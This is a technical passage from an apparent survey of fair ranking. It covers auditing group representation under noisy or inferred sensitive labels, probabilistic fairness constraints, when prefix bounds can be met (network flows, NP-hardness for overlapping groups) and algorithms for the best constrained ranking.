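The checks so far all count group members, so the auditor must know who belongs to which group. Organisations often don't know. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a US law that stops lenders from asking applicants about race or religion. Some organisations infer the missing labels from names, addresses or photographs. Others hold labels made deliberately unreliable by randomised response, a privacy method in which a computer flips each person's label with a publicly known probability.

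Mehrotra and Vishnoi use one noise model for all these cases. Each candidate i belongs to group ℓ with a known probability P(i, ℓ), independently of the other candidates.

With randomised response, the probabilities follow from the flipping rate. Suppose a pool of 200 has 80 members of B, and each label flips with a probability of 20%. On average, 64 members of B keep their label and 24 members of A gain it, so 88 people are labelled B. Someone labelled B has a 64/88, or 73%, chance of belonging to B, while someone labelled A has a 14% chance.

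Even fairly reliable labels leave a lot of doubt about whether a short list meets its minimums. In the running example, the list with B in places 3, 5, 8 and 10 meets every exact minimum. If each of those labels has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that the list really meets every minimum is 76%.

### What inferred labels do to a fair re-ranking

Ghazimatin and colleagues illustrate the danger of mislabeling with a ranking of Bob, Charles, Alicia and Clair, in that order. A tool labels Bob and Alicia correctly but labels Charles a woman and Clair a man. According to the labels, the order is man, woman, woman, man, which satisfies a 50% target at every prefix. In fact, both men rank ahead of both women, so the top two has no women when it should have one.

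Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested how such labels affect DetConstSort, a LinkedIn algorithm that re-ranks candidates to meet minimums at every prefix. They simulated 1,000 people per group with random scores, re-ranked them towards one of six target distributions, and examined the first 300 places. They varied label accuracy from 10% to 100% and repeated each setting 100 times.

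Representation got worse as label accuracy fell, and at low accuracy some re-ranked lists were less fair than the score order. This is partly due to the design. When the targets were equal, the score order was a random mix of equally large groups. It was therefore already close to its target, and re-ranking with wrong labels could easily make it worse.

The three case studies used real rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 US start-up founders and 1,115 equestrians. Gender was self-identified, and three crowd workers judged each person's race from a photograph. Ghosh and colleagues compared re-rankings based on these labels with re-rankings based on labels inferred by four combinations of tools, three using names and one using faces.

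For the chess players, all four combinations produced much less fair rankings than the reference labels did, and one produced a ranking less fair than the original order. That combination labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White. Places meant for Hispanic men went to other people, and Hispanic men ended up with a smaller share than before the re-ranking. Among the founders, all five people the tools labelled as Hispanic men were White or Asian.

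The equestrian rankings were closer to those based on the reference labels, but most of the tools still left Asian men under-represented. Results can therefore be good on average but poor for a small group, where a few wrong labels have a large effect. The usual measure of ranking quality did not help detect such failures, because it was nearly the same whether or not the re-ranking had worked.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers should not give inferred labels to fair ranking algorithms unless the labels are extremely accurate. Their evidence comes from one algorithm, but the problem affects any method that treats inferred labels as correct.

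### Why one guess per candidate is not enough

Assigning each candidate to their most likely group can hide a large imbalance. Suppose half the places in a list go to people who certainly belong to B, and the other half to people who each have a 51% chance of belonging to A and a 49% chance of belonging to B. The most likely labels give an even split, but B holds about 75% of the places on average. Mehrotra and Vishnoi use a similar example to prove that ranking by most likely labels can violate equal representation.

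In *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) found this bias in a commercial US voter file that labels each voter with their most likely race. In North Carolina, where most voters report their own race, the share labelled African-American was 28.2% lower than the self-reported share. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of that gap and choosing the most likely label accounted for the other 11.9, so better probabilities alone would not have removed the bias.

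Drawing each label at random from the candidate's probabilities gives the right group sizes on average, but it fails when an algorithm then chooses among many candidates. Suppose 10,000 high-scoring people each have a 1% chance of belonging to A. About 100 of them will be labeled A by chance. An algorithm that needs 50 members of A for a list of 100 will pick 50 of these people, since they score better than anyone who certainly belongs to A. The list looks balanced, but on average only one of the 100 people on it belongs to A.

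### The (ε, δ)-constraint

Mehrotra and Vishnoi keep the probabilities and ask how likely a ranking is to respect its bounds. A ranking satisfies their (ε, δ)-constraint if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the true labels,

number of members of group ℓ in the top k ≤ U(k, ℓ) × (1 + ε(k)) for every group ℓ and every k.

The ranking is fixed and the group labels are random, so a δ of 0.05 means a 5% chance that at least one group exceeds its relaxed maximum at one or more prefixes.

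The slack ε(k) depends on the position because a single value for the whole list doesn't work. The proof needs only the first two places:

1. Suppose there are two groups, each with a target of a half, and every candidate has a 50% chance of belonging to either one.
2. The top two may then include at most one member of each group.
3. Whichever two candidates come first, they belong to the same group with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.
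4. When they do, that group has two members where the bound allows one, which is double the maximum.
5. Any slack below 1 therefore fails at least half the time, so no ranking can satisfy the constraint with a δ below one half.

A slack of 1 at every prefix would avoid the failure, but only by removing the limit.

Further down the list, the errors partly cancel out. With fifty-fifty labels, the number of group members in the top k has an average of k/2 and a standard deviation of √k/2. The standard deviation is therefore 1/√k of the average, and the slack needed for a given confidence level shrinks at about the same rate. The last two rows of the table give the requirement for 95% confidence at each prefix considered alone.

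| Prefix length k | 4 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for each group | 2 | 13 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of the count | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation ÷ average (1/√k) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Count that must be allowed | 4 | 17 | 60 |
| Slack | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

At k = 4, 95% confidence is possible only if one group may take all four places. At k = 100, a limit of 60 is enough. More reliable labels reduce the slack needed. If every candidate's membership probability is either 10% or 90%, the standard deviation at k = 100 falls from 5 to 3. Smaller groups need more slack relative to their size, because this relative slack depends on 1/√U and their maximum U is lower.

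### What the method guarantees

If P(i, ℓ) is the probability that candidate i belongs to group ℓ, the expected number of group ℓ members in the top k is the sum of P(i, ℓ) over those k candidates. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method limits this sum for every k, without assigning anyone a group label.

The limits are relaxed slightly, because strict limits on averages can exclude excellent rankings. Suppose one candidate is very valuable and certainly belongs to A, while every other candidate has no value and a 50% chance of belonging to A. If the valuable candidate is ranked in the first k positions, those positions contain (k + 1)/2 members of A on average, just over the limit of k/2. A strict limit would therefore exclude the valuable candidate.

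The relaxation depends on

γ(k) = 12 × ln(2ng/δ) × √(1/U),

where U is the smallest maximum of any group at that prefix. For any constant c above 1, the best ranking under the relaxed limits satisfies the (ε, δ)-constraint with ε(k) = cγ(k). It is also at least as useful as any ranking that satisfies the constraint with the smaller slack (c − √c)γ(k).

Finding this ranking exactly is computationally hard, so the practical algorithm first allows a candidate to be split between places and then rounds the result to a whole ranking. Rounding can upset the balance between groups. If the best woman and the best man each hold half of first place, the second-best woman and man each hold half of second place, and so on, the split ranking is perfectly balanced. But it is also an equal mixture of an all-female list and an all-male list, and picking one of those at random would give a list with only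 one gender. The algorithm instead merges the lists step by step, which keeps the group counts close to their averages. This lowers utility somewhat and increases the slack by a constant factor.

The guarantee has the right form, but its constant is too large for ordinary lists. With two equally represented groups, 100 places and a δ of 0.05, the slack γ is about 15 at k = 100, though a slack of 1 is enough to remove the limit. γ doesn't fall below 1 until a list has roughly 70,000 places. The paper also gives a sharper formula for bounds that grow in proportion to k, as these do, which reduces γ to 0.42 in the same example.

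A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better. For some sets of probabilities, no ranking can satisfy the constraint if the slack at any prefix is below both 1 and

√(ln(1/(4δ)) / (2U)).

With four equal groups and a δ of 0.05, this gives about 0.90 at k = 4, 0.36 at k = 25 and 0.18 at k = 100. The paper states the result for equal representation in general, but its proof requires a group whose maximum is at most a quarter of k, so it doesn't cover two equal groups. The upper and lower bounds both shrink as 1/√U and differ only by constant and logarithmic factors.

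### Gains over methods that use labels

Mehrotra and Vishnoi tested the method by filling 25 places from pools of 500 candidates. They scored each ranking from 0 in the worst case to 1 when the groups are equally represented, giving more weight to shorter prefixes. Three existing fair-ranking algorithms, including one from LinkedIn, received each candidate's most likely label, while the new method received the probabilities.

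| Data | Algorithms using most likely labels | Method using probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial candidates, two groups | 0.68 or less | 0.81 |
| Image search results, two groups | 0.77 or less | 0.81 |
| Chess players, four groups | about 0.61 | 0.67 |

In the artificial data, 40% of the labels assigning someone to the minority were wrong, compared with 10% for the majority. Under strict bounds, the three label-based algorithms did worse than ranking by score alone, which reached 0.75. The new method kept at least 98% of the maximum utility.

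Unequal error rates explain much of this advantage. When the two groups' error rates differed by 20 percentage points, the new method scored 12% higher than two of the three label-based algorithms. At 10 points it scored 4% higher, and at 5 points the advantage disappeared. In a separate test on images with perfectly accurate labels, it scored 3.3% lower than all three.

These experiments don't test the guarantee. Mehrotra and Vishnoi replaced the factor 12 × ln(2ng/δ) with 1/20. For two groups and a δ of 0.05, this makes the relaxation about 1,800 times smaller. They also reported average representation rather than how often a ranking stayed within its bounds.

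### Are the probabilities right?

Ghosh and colleagues had already raised two objections to ranking with uncertain labels. The first is that such methods are fair only on average over many rankings, which may be acceptable for online dating but not for hiring. The (ε, δ)-constraint partly addresses this because it limits the chance of failure for each list. The second objection, that it may be impossible to find out how often an inference tool is wrong, is harder to address.

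The guarantee requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that among candidates given a 70% chance of belonging to a group, 70% belong to it. The probabilities in Mehrotra and Vishnoi's own data were far from calibrated. Among images given a 25% to 50% chance of showing a man, more than 75% showed one. Among chess players given more than a 75% chance of being a non-White man, only 31% were. The guarantee therefore didn't apply, though the method still beat the alternatives on both datasets.

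Calibration also depends on what counts as the true label. Ghosh and colleagues point out that Airbnb deliberately uses perceived race to look for discrimination by hosts, who react to what they see. Probabilities calibrated to self-reported race could be wrong for that purpose.

Calibration on a whole population doesn't ensure calibration at the top of a ranking either. Ghazimatin and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how the labeling errors relate to the scores, an auditor cannot use inferred labels to distinguish a fair ranking process from a maximally unfair one. Suppose a tool labels everyone in the top half of the ranking A and everyone in the bottom half B. The auditor would see the same data if the labels were correct and the ranking completely separated the groups, or if the groups were evenly mixed and the tool was only reacting to something that goes with a high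 score.

### Are the errors independent?

Errors from randomised response are independent by design, but errors from tools that infer group membership may be correlated. For example, a tool that misclassifies names from one region will make the same mistake for many candidates.

Even a weak correlation between labels matters in a long list. If each label is fifty-fifty and every pair has correlation r, the variance of the count grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. With r = 0.05, the standard deviation at k = 100 rises from 10% of the average count to 24%. It never falls below about 22%, however long the list, so the slack no longer shrinks towards zero.

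Another approach assumes a maximum number of wrong labels but nothing about which ones are wrong. *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets* (2024) does this for clustering, the task of sorting items into similar sets, and requires the bounds to hold in the worst case. The same requirement would be restrictive in a short ranking. If up to two of the candidates labelled B might belong to A, guaranteeing one member of B in the top three would mean giving all three places to candidates labelled B.

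### Measuring a group's share without labelling individuals

An auditor who only needs a group's share of a prefix can correct the total instead of the individual labels. Suppose a tool labels 80% of women and 10% of men as women. If it labels 24% of a prefix as women, the corrected share is (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 20%.

The correction depends on accurate error rates, which may differ between search results and the data used to train the tool. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, therefore run the same search on a separate collection with known labels and measure the tool's errors on those results. They tested this on Wikipedia articles with 97 searches and a labelled collection of 10,000 articles. When they estimated a measure similar to NDKL, counting the tool's labels gave an average error of 0.068 for gender and 0.212 for geographic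 location. Their best version reduced these errors to 0.037 and 0.132.

The shortest prefix in the test had 50 places, and the estimates generally got less accurate as prefixes got shorter. The method doesn't yet provide confidence intervals, so an auditor can't tell whether an apparent shortfall is larger than the likely error. These limitations make it more suitable for monitoring a search engine than for checking a shortlist of ten.

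Other recent work avoids group labels or makes training less sensitive to errors in them. Kliachkin and colleagues randomly perturb a starting order without using group labels, generate several rankings and keep the one that scores best on a chosen measure. This can weaken a bias in the starting order, but nobody can check whether the result meets a group's bounds without labels. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) aims to train models that are equally good across groups at scoring positive cases above negative ones, even when some group labels are wrong. This goal differs from meeting a minimum count at each prefix.

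### Two meanings of confidence

The significance level α and the failure probability δ are probabilities over different things, although an auditor might describe a value of 0.05 for either as "95% confidence". In the tests by Zehlike and colleagues and by Cartier van Dissel and colleagues, the labels are known, and α concerns the other rankings that a fair process might have produced. Under the (ε, δ)-constraint, the ranking is fixed, and δ concerns the labels its items might have. Ghazimatin and colleagues similarly distinguish the fairness of a ranking process from the fairness of a single ranking.

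The score order in the running example has a FA\*IR fairness score of 31%. If each label has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that the score order misses at least one exact minimum for B is 78%. If the auditor confirms that every label is correct, that chance rises to 100%, while the fairness score stays at 31%. Collecting more lists from the same employer would not establish who belongs to B in this list.

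Lowering α makes it easier for a ranking to pass, while lowering δ makes it harder at the same slack, because the auditor must be surer that the bounds hold. Demanding "more confidence" therefore protects the organisation that made the ranking if it means a lower α, but protects the group if it means a lower δ.

Both kinds of uncertainty can affect the same audit. Suppose a process gives B 20% of the places when a fair process would give it 40%, and 10% of labels flip at random. On average, B then appears to hold 26% of the places, compared with 42% under the fair process. The apparent gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16, or to 12 if 20% of labels flip, so the auditor needs more places or more lists to detect the same disadvantage.

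## Finding out whether any ranking can meet the bounds

Sometimes no ranking of the available candidates can satisfy a set of bounds, because a group has too few members or because the bounds contradict each other. Whoever sets the bounds should check for this first, so that they don't fault a ranking for missing bounds that no ranking could meet.

### Testing groups that do not overlap

Simple arithmetic shows whether the bounds at a single prefix can be met. Any maximum that exceeds the number of candidates in its group is first lowered to that number. *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* then gives the exact conditions for the top k: no group's minimum may exceed its maximum, the minimums must add up to at most k, and the maximums must add up to at least k.

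Suppose the employer in the running example wants equal representation, but the pool has 12 members of A and only 8 of B. After rounding, the top 17 must include at least eight members of B and the top 18 at least nine, so the employer can fill at most 17 places under this rule. As Aledo and colleagues point out, the last prefix in a ranking of the whole pool contains everyone, so its bounds must fit the pool's proportions.

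If the rules set only minimums, and these never fall as the prefix gets longer, passing the arithmetic check at every prefix guarantees that a ranking exists. The same is true of maximums alone. But when the rules set both, the bounds at two prefixes can conflict even if each can be met on its own. For example, if the top two must exclude group B and the top three must include at least two of its members, two people would need to be in third place. The conflict can also involve different groups. If the top two may include only members of C, and the top three must include one member each of A and B, then A and B both need third place.

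Celis and colleagues test all the prefixes together by treating the ranking as a flow through a network:

1. Each candidate is one unit of flow and can enter only the channel for their own group.
2. Each channel runs past the places from last to first, and a unit leaves it at the place its candidate fills.
3. Each place accepts exactly one unit.
4. Everyone in the top k passes through the section of the channel just before place k, so that section must carry at least L(k, ℓ) and at most U(k, ℓ) units.

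A ranking that meets the bounds exists if the network can carry n units within these limits. Standard algorithms can check this in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

### Why rounded bounds fit together

All the limits in the network are whole numbers, so by a standard theorem about flows, if the network can carry a flow that splits candidates into fractions, it can also carry one that keeps them whole.

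This explains why minimums of ⌊pk⌋ and maximums of ⌈pk⌉ never contradict each other when candidates are plentiful. If we divide each place among the groups in proportion to their target shares, B gets 0.4 of each place and A gets 0.6. After k places, each group has exactly pk, which lies between its rounded bounds. This divided ranking meets every bound, so a ranking of whole candidates that meets them must also exist.

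Baruah and colleagues used this argument to prove that proportionately fair schedules exist. Their network connects each turn owed to a task with the times when the task may take it, and sharing the resource in proportion to the tasks' weights provides the fractional flow. The network covers a full cycle of the schedule, which can be very long, so they designed a separate algorithm to build schedules quickly. A ranking has a fixed number of places, so its network stays small.

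"Plentiful" means that each group has at least ⌈pn⌉ candidates for a list of n places. This is always true when the target shares come from the pool itself. The argument also covers ranges of shares if the lower shares add up to at most 100% and the upper shares to at least 100%. Some set of exact targets then lies within the ranges, and a ranking that meets the rounded bounds for those targets also meets the wider bounds set by the ranges.

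### Dead ends

Even when a ranking that meets the bounds exists, software that fills the places from the top may not find it. It can satisfy every bound so far and then reach a place that two groups both need.

Geyik and colleagues illustrate the risk with three groups whose target shares are 55%, 30% and 15%. The first nine places hold five members of the first group, three of the second and one of the third. The table gives the minimum and maximum number of members for each group from there on.

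| Prefix length k | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% group | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 6–7 | 7–8 | 7–8 |
| 30% group | 2–3 | 3–3 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| 15% group | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–3 |

At place 10, all three groups already meet their minimums. The 30% group is at its maximum, so the place must go to one of the other two. The 55% group needs another member by place 11, while the 15% group doesn't need one until place 14. Geyik and colleagues therefore prefer the 55% group.

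If the 15% group takes place 10 instead, the 55% group can take place 11 and the list can continue within its bounds. Geyik and colleagues prove that with up to three groups, and enough candidates in each, their algorithms never reach a place they can't fill within the bounds. If two groups both needed the next place, they would together be more than one member behind their shares. The third group would then be more than one member ahead, which its maximum forbids.

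That protection disappears if the software doesn't enforce the maximums. With shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, it could give the first two places to the smallest group without breaking any minimum, but both large groups would then need third place to meet their minimums.

With four groups, the software can reach a dead end even if it respects both kinds of bound. Suppose groups W and X have target shares of 40% each, and Y and Z have 10% each. If the highest scorers come from Y and Z, they can take the first two places, because each small group may have one member in the top two. But the top three must include a member of W and a member of X, and only one place remains. The order W, X, Y, W, X, W, X, Z, W, X satisfies every bound for ten places, so the failure comes from how the first two places were filled. In simulations with random target shares, Geyik and colleagues found that their simplest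 algorithm missed more minimums as the number of groups rose. Their other algorithms look ahead or revise earlier choices.

*Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* gives a condition that rules out dead ends between two prefixes. From the shorter prefix to the longer one, no bound may fall or grow by a larger factor than the prefix length does. The example violates this condition because the minimum for W rises from zero in the top two to one in the top three. If the bounds apply only at places 10, 20, 30 and so on, they grow in proportion to the prefix length, and any valid top ten can be extended to a valid top 20.

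### Groups that overlap

The problem becomes much harder when each candidate belongs to several groups, such as those defined by gender, ethnicity and age. Suppose a conference has five candidates for a panel of three, and no two panelists may share a region, a profession or an age band.

| Candidate | Region | Profession | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | Law | Under 35 |
| 2 | North | Finance | 35–50 |
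| 3 | South | Law | 35–50 |
| 4 | South | Finance | Over 50 |
| 5 | East | IT | Under 35 |

Each region, profession and age band has at least one candidate, but no panel works. A panel from three different regions must include candidate 5, which rules out candidate 1 because both are under 35. The northern panellist must then be candidate 2, who shares an age band with candidate 3 and a profession with candidate 4, so neither can take the third place. Any two of the three rules can be met together. For example, candidates 1, 4 and 5 differ in region and profession.

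With five candidates, the organisers can try all ten panels. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten people from 100, and no known shortcut works in every case. Celis and colleagues prove that deciding whether any ranking meets the bounds is NP-hard once an item can have three properties. NP-hard means that a polynomial-time method for this problem would also give polynomial-time methods for many other problems that have no known one.

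The proof starts from hypergraph matching, a problem already known to be NP-hard. An ordinary graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two of them. In a hypergraph, an edge can join three or more. The matching problem is to decide whether a hypergraph has n edges, no two of which share a vertex.

Celis and colleagues turn each hyperedge into an item and each vertex into a property. Candidate 1, for instance, is a hyperedge that joins "North", "law" and "under 35". If every property has an upper bound of one, no two chosen hyperedges can share a vertex. A valid list of n items therefore exists exactly when the hypergraph has n disjoint hyperedges, so a fast test for rankings would also solve the matching problem. The proof doesn't depend on the order of the list, so the difficulty comes from choosing which items to include.

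When each candidate has two properties, we can represent the candidate as an ordinary edge between them, which makes the problem easier. *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2017) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for choosing a single committee in this case, provided each member adds a separate amount to the committee's score. The ranking paper left the two-property case open for bounds at every prefix.

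Overlapping groups are easier to handle if they nest inside each other, as countries do within continents. Software can then test a single prefix efficiently with network flows. It also helps if the attributes form few combinations. Two genders and three ethnic groups make six combinations, and candidates with the same combination are interchangeable for this test. A list of up to ten places can hold only 8,008 different mixes of the six. Software can start from an empty list, add one candidate at a time to each mix it has kept, and keep the new mixes that satisfy the bounds. Three attributes with three values each, however, make 27 combinations and about 348 million mixes.

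Lang and Skowron (2015), in *Multi-Attribute Proportional Representation*, found a similar pattern for committees that must match target shares exactly. The general problem is NP-complete, but they solve it in polynomial time when the number of attributes is fixed. Their method also groups candidates by their combination of attribute values, so each attribute must have few possible values.

NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and real cases may be easier. In *DiRe Committee*, Relia (2021) tested a search method for committees that must satisfy minimums for groups of candidates and groups of voters. It found the best committee in under two minutes for all the real-world problems and 63% of the artificial ones.

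Another approach replaces overlapping groups with their intersections, such as "women under 35". Geyik and colleagues do this, and *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) similarly combines several attributes into one. If the bounds apply only to the intersections, the groups no longer overlap and the network test works again. But meeting these bounds doesn't guarantee proportional representation for the broader groups. Suppose two genders and three age bands make six equal intersections. Three men from different age bands can fill the top three without breaking any rounded bound, although a separate rule for women would require at least one woman.

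### Why small violations do not solve the problem

Allowing some slack does not, in general, make the test easy. Celis and colleagues prove that, for any constant c, it is NP-hard to distinguish the case where some ranking satisfies all the upper bounds from the case where every ranking exceeds at least one of them by a factor of c.

The proof uses another hard problem, finding a large set of people in a network who are all strangers to one another. The list may include at most one person from each group of c + 1 people who all know one another. A list that exceeds these limits by no more than a factor of c has at most c people from each group, so it never includes a whole group. A theorem about large networks then guarantees that the list contains a fairly large set of strangers, and finding even a rough approximation to the largest such set is NP-hard.

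In this construction, one person can belong to a very large number of groups, so it is less relevant to shortlists in which each person has only a gender, an ethnicity and an age band.

### Enough items with room to spare

Celis and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a valid ranking exists when the rules set only maximums. The condition holds if, for every place k, there are at least n items whose groups all have a maximum that rises by at least one between k − 1 and k.

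When software reaches place k, the list contains fewer than n items, so at least one qualifying item is still available. Adding it raises the count of each of its groups by one, and the maximums for those groups rise by at least one. The list therefore stays within its bounds, and the software can always fill the next place.

Celis and colleagues expect the condition to hold in web search, where there are far more pages than results shown and relatively few types of page. It always holds if at least n pages belong to none of the limited groups, because these pages can fill any place. A shortlist of job applicants usually doesn't have enough people outside the limited groups, since every applicant has a gender and an age.

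In the running example, the condition fails at four of the ten places. At places 3 and 8, only B's maximum rises, and B has eight candidates, fewer than the ten the condition requires. That requirement is stricter than necessary. When place k is filled, at most k − 1 candidates are already in the list, so k qualifying candidates at each place k would be enough to show that a ranking exists, and B has that many at both places. At places 5 and 10, neither group's maximum rises, so no candidate qualifies, and a larger pool would not help. Many rankings still satisfy these bounds because a group can use room left over from earlier places, so failing the condition does not prove that the bounds are impossible.

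For a single committee, Celis, Huang and Vishnoi suggest letting each group's share differ from its share of the pool by up to five percentage points. A random committee is then likely to satisfy the bounds, and finding one that does shows that they can be met. This could help with cases such as New Zealand's parliament, which they describe as needing representation by party, special interest group and Māori identity. The method works best for large committees. For one group with 40% of a large pool, about 74% of random committees of 100 would satisfy the bounds, compared with 99.9% of committees of 1,000. The chance is lower when the bounds for several groups must hold at once, or when they apply at every prefix of a ranking.

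### What to relax when no ranking exists

The best change depends on where the conflict is. If the employer in the running example wants equal representation across all 20 places, the conflict starts only at place 18, because B has run out of candidates. Lowering B's minimum share to 40% and raising A's maximum share to 60% would resolve it, but would also cut B's minimum in the top ten from five to four. It is better to leave the bounds on the first 17 places unchanged and let A fill the last three. Geyik and colleagues suggest a similar fallback: when one group runs out of candidates, the software takes the next-best candidate from another group. The employer could also look for more candidates from B.

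If bounds at neighbouring prefixes contradict each other, the designer can keep only those that matter most, such as the ones at the end of each page. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) allows bounds at any chosen set of prefixes. Readers who stop between those prefixes then have no guarantee of proportional representation. The designer can also drop the maximums and keep the minimums. If the groups do not overlap, adding up the minimums can then show whether any ranking meets them.

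When groups overlap, the designer may have to decide which attribute matters least. The conference can form a panel by relaxing any one of its three rules, but each choice gives a different panel. Candidates 3, 4 and 5 include two southerners, candidates 2, 4 and 5 include two people from finance, and candidates 1, 4 and 5 include two people under 35. The organisers should rank the rules by importance before they see the candidates, so that they cannot choose which rule to relax in order to favour someone.

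## Computing the best ranking that meets the bounds

In the running example, 64 rankings of ten places meet every bound, even counting only those that keep each group in score order. The employer has to pick one and usually wants the one that loses the least utility.

### The value of a ranking

Celis and colleagues give each candidate i a value W(i, j) in each place j. The best ranking is the one with the highest total value among those that meet the bounds. With x(i, j) equal to 1 if candidate i is in place j and 0 otherwise, the task is to maximise

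sum over all i and j of W(i, j) × x(i, j).

Most of their algorithms rely on three properties of these values. A better candidate is worth at least as much as a weaker one in any place, every candidate is worth at least as much in a higher place, and better candidates gain at least as much from moving up. The third property is called the Monge condition. If candidate 1 is better than candidate 2, and place s is above place t, then

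W(1, s) + W(2, t) ≥ W(1, t) + W(2, s).

In other words, putting the better of two candidates in the higher of two places never lowers the total.

The most common measure of ranking quality, discounted cumulative gain (DCG), has all three properties. It multiplies each candidate's score by the weight of their place, usually 1/log₂(1 + j), and adds the results. If the two scores are a₁ and a₂ and the two weights are v(s) and v(t), the left side of the inequality exceeds the right by (a₁ − a₂) × (v(s) − v(t)), which is never negative. Celis and colleagues show that several other measures qualify, including versions of Spearman's rho, which is higher when the ranking is closer to the score order. All these measures add up a separate value for each candidate, so they don't account for overlap between candidates. For example, two nearly identical web pages both count in full, even though the second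 adds little information.

Suppose that A1 in the running example scores 100 and each later candidate in the score order scores five points less than the one before, down to 55 for B3 in tenth place and 50 for B4 in eleventh. The score order then has a DCG of 377.0, the highest possible without constraints.

### Separate groups with maximums only

If each candidate belongs to one group and the rules set only maximums, a greedy algorithm finds the best ranking. It fills the places from the top, each time taking the best remaining candidate who doesn't push a group over its maximum. With two groups whose target shares add up to one, maximums are enough, because a maximum for one group also sets a minimum for the other.

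| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next candidate from A | A1 | A2 | A3 | A3 | A4 | A4 | A5 | A6 | A6 | A7 |
| Next candidate from B | B1 | B1 | B1 | B2 | B2 | B3 | B3 | B3 | B4 | B4 |
| Members of A if A takes the place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Maximum for A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Choice | A1 | A2 | B1 | A3 | B2 | A4 | A5 | B3 | A6 | B4 |

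At each step, the next candidate from A has a higher score than the next from B. The algorithm therefore chooses A wherever the maximum permits, and B takes places 3, 5, 8 and 10. The result is A1, A2, B1, A3, B2, A4, A5, B3, A6, B4. Compared with the score order, B4 replaces A7, and nobody else moves by more than two places.

This ranking has a DCG of 373.1, or 99.0% of the score order's. The worst of the 64 permitted rankings puts B in places 1, 3, 6 and 8 and reaches 96.1%, so choosing this ranking instead avoids about three quarters of the worst ranking's loss in DCG.

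Celis and colleagues prove that the greedy ranking is optimal by improving any rival ranking one swap at a time:

1. Within each group, put the rival's candidates in score order and use only the best ones. This never lowers the value and doesn't change any group's count.
2. Find the first place where the rival differs from the greedy ranking. The greedy algorithm chose the best candidate the maximums allowed there, so the rival has someone no better in that place.
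3. If the greedy choice appears further down the rival ranking, swap the two candidates. By the Monge condition, the value does not fall. If the greedy choice is missing from the rival, substitute it, which doesn't lower the value either.
4. The swap adds one member of the greedy choice's group to the prefixes between the two places. The rival had no other member of that group there, and the maximum does not fall further down the list, so the ranking still meets its bounds.
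5. Repeat until the two rankings are the same.

For example, the ranking with B in places 1, 3, 6 and 8 starts with B1 and A1. Swapping them raises the DCG by (100 − 85) × (1 − 0.63), or about 5.5.

The algorithm uses the scores only to order the candidates. The same ranking therefore remains optimal if the employer changes the scores without changing their order, or replaces the logarithmic weights with any others that decrease down the list. This helps when nobody knows exactly how much attention each place receives. The algorithm is also fast. After one pass through the pool to sort candidates into groups, it compares at most g candidates for each of the n places.

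General-purpose linear programming software can find the same optimum, although it allows solutions that split items between places. Suppose four items fill four places, and at most one of items 1 and 2 may be in the top two. An equal mixture of the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 2, 1 meets this limit on average, though the first order breaks it. Celis and colleagues prove that, for values with the three properties above, such mixtures never score higher than the best single ranking when groups do not overlap and the rules set only maximums.

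### Separate groups with minimums and maximums

When the bounds include minimums and there are four groups, the greedy algorithm can reach a position that no candidate can fill without violating a bound. The swapping proof also fails with minimums, because moving one group's candidate down can leave that group below its minimum.

Celis and colleagues solve this case by adding costs to the network that tests whether a ranking exists. In that network, each candidate is a unit of flow that enters a channel for their group, passes the places from last to first, and leaves at the place they fill. The section of the channel just before place k now has a separate lane for each of the best candidates in the group, up to the group's maximum there. Using candidate i's lane costs

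W(i, k + 1) − W(i, k),

where W(i, n + 1) is zero. This cost is negative, because moving up a place adds value.

The costs along a route add up to the negative of the candidate's value in the place where the route ends. For example, if A1 takes eighth place, the unit crosses the sections for places 10, 9 and 8. A1's values in those places are 28.9, 30.1 and 31.5, so the costs are −28.9, −1.2 and −1.4, which add up to −31.5. The minimum-cost flow of n units therefore gives the ranking with the highest value.

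Within a channel, a unit of flow could move from one candidate's lane to another's, mixing up the candidates. The Monge condition prevents this from affecting the result. Better candidates gain more from each step up, so the best way to send three units through any section is along the lanes of the group's three best candidates.

To enforce a minimum of L, the method subtracts a very large number from the cost of the L lowest-cost lanes in that section. Leaving any of them empty then raises the total cost by more than all possible gains elsewhere could lower it. If the minimum-cost flow still leaves one of them empty, no ranking meets the bounds.

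A standard algorithm builds the flow one unit at a time, always along the lowest-cost available route, and can reroute earlier units to make room. Its running time is proportional to n²m log m. Only the best n members of each group can appear in an optimal ranking, so with 100 places and two groups, the algorithm needs to consider at most 200 candidates and takes roughly 15 million steps. This is practical but much slower than the greedy algorithm. Celis and colleagues left open whether a method for both kinds of bound could be nearly as fast as the greedy one.

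### Few types of candidate

Another exact method works even when groups overlap, provided the candidates fall into only a few types. Two candidates have the same type if they belong to exactly the same groups. Swapping them never changes a group's count, so the best ranking uses the best candidates of each type and, within each type, ranks better candidates higher.
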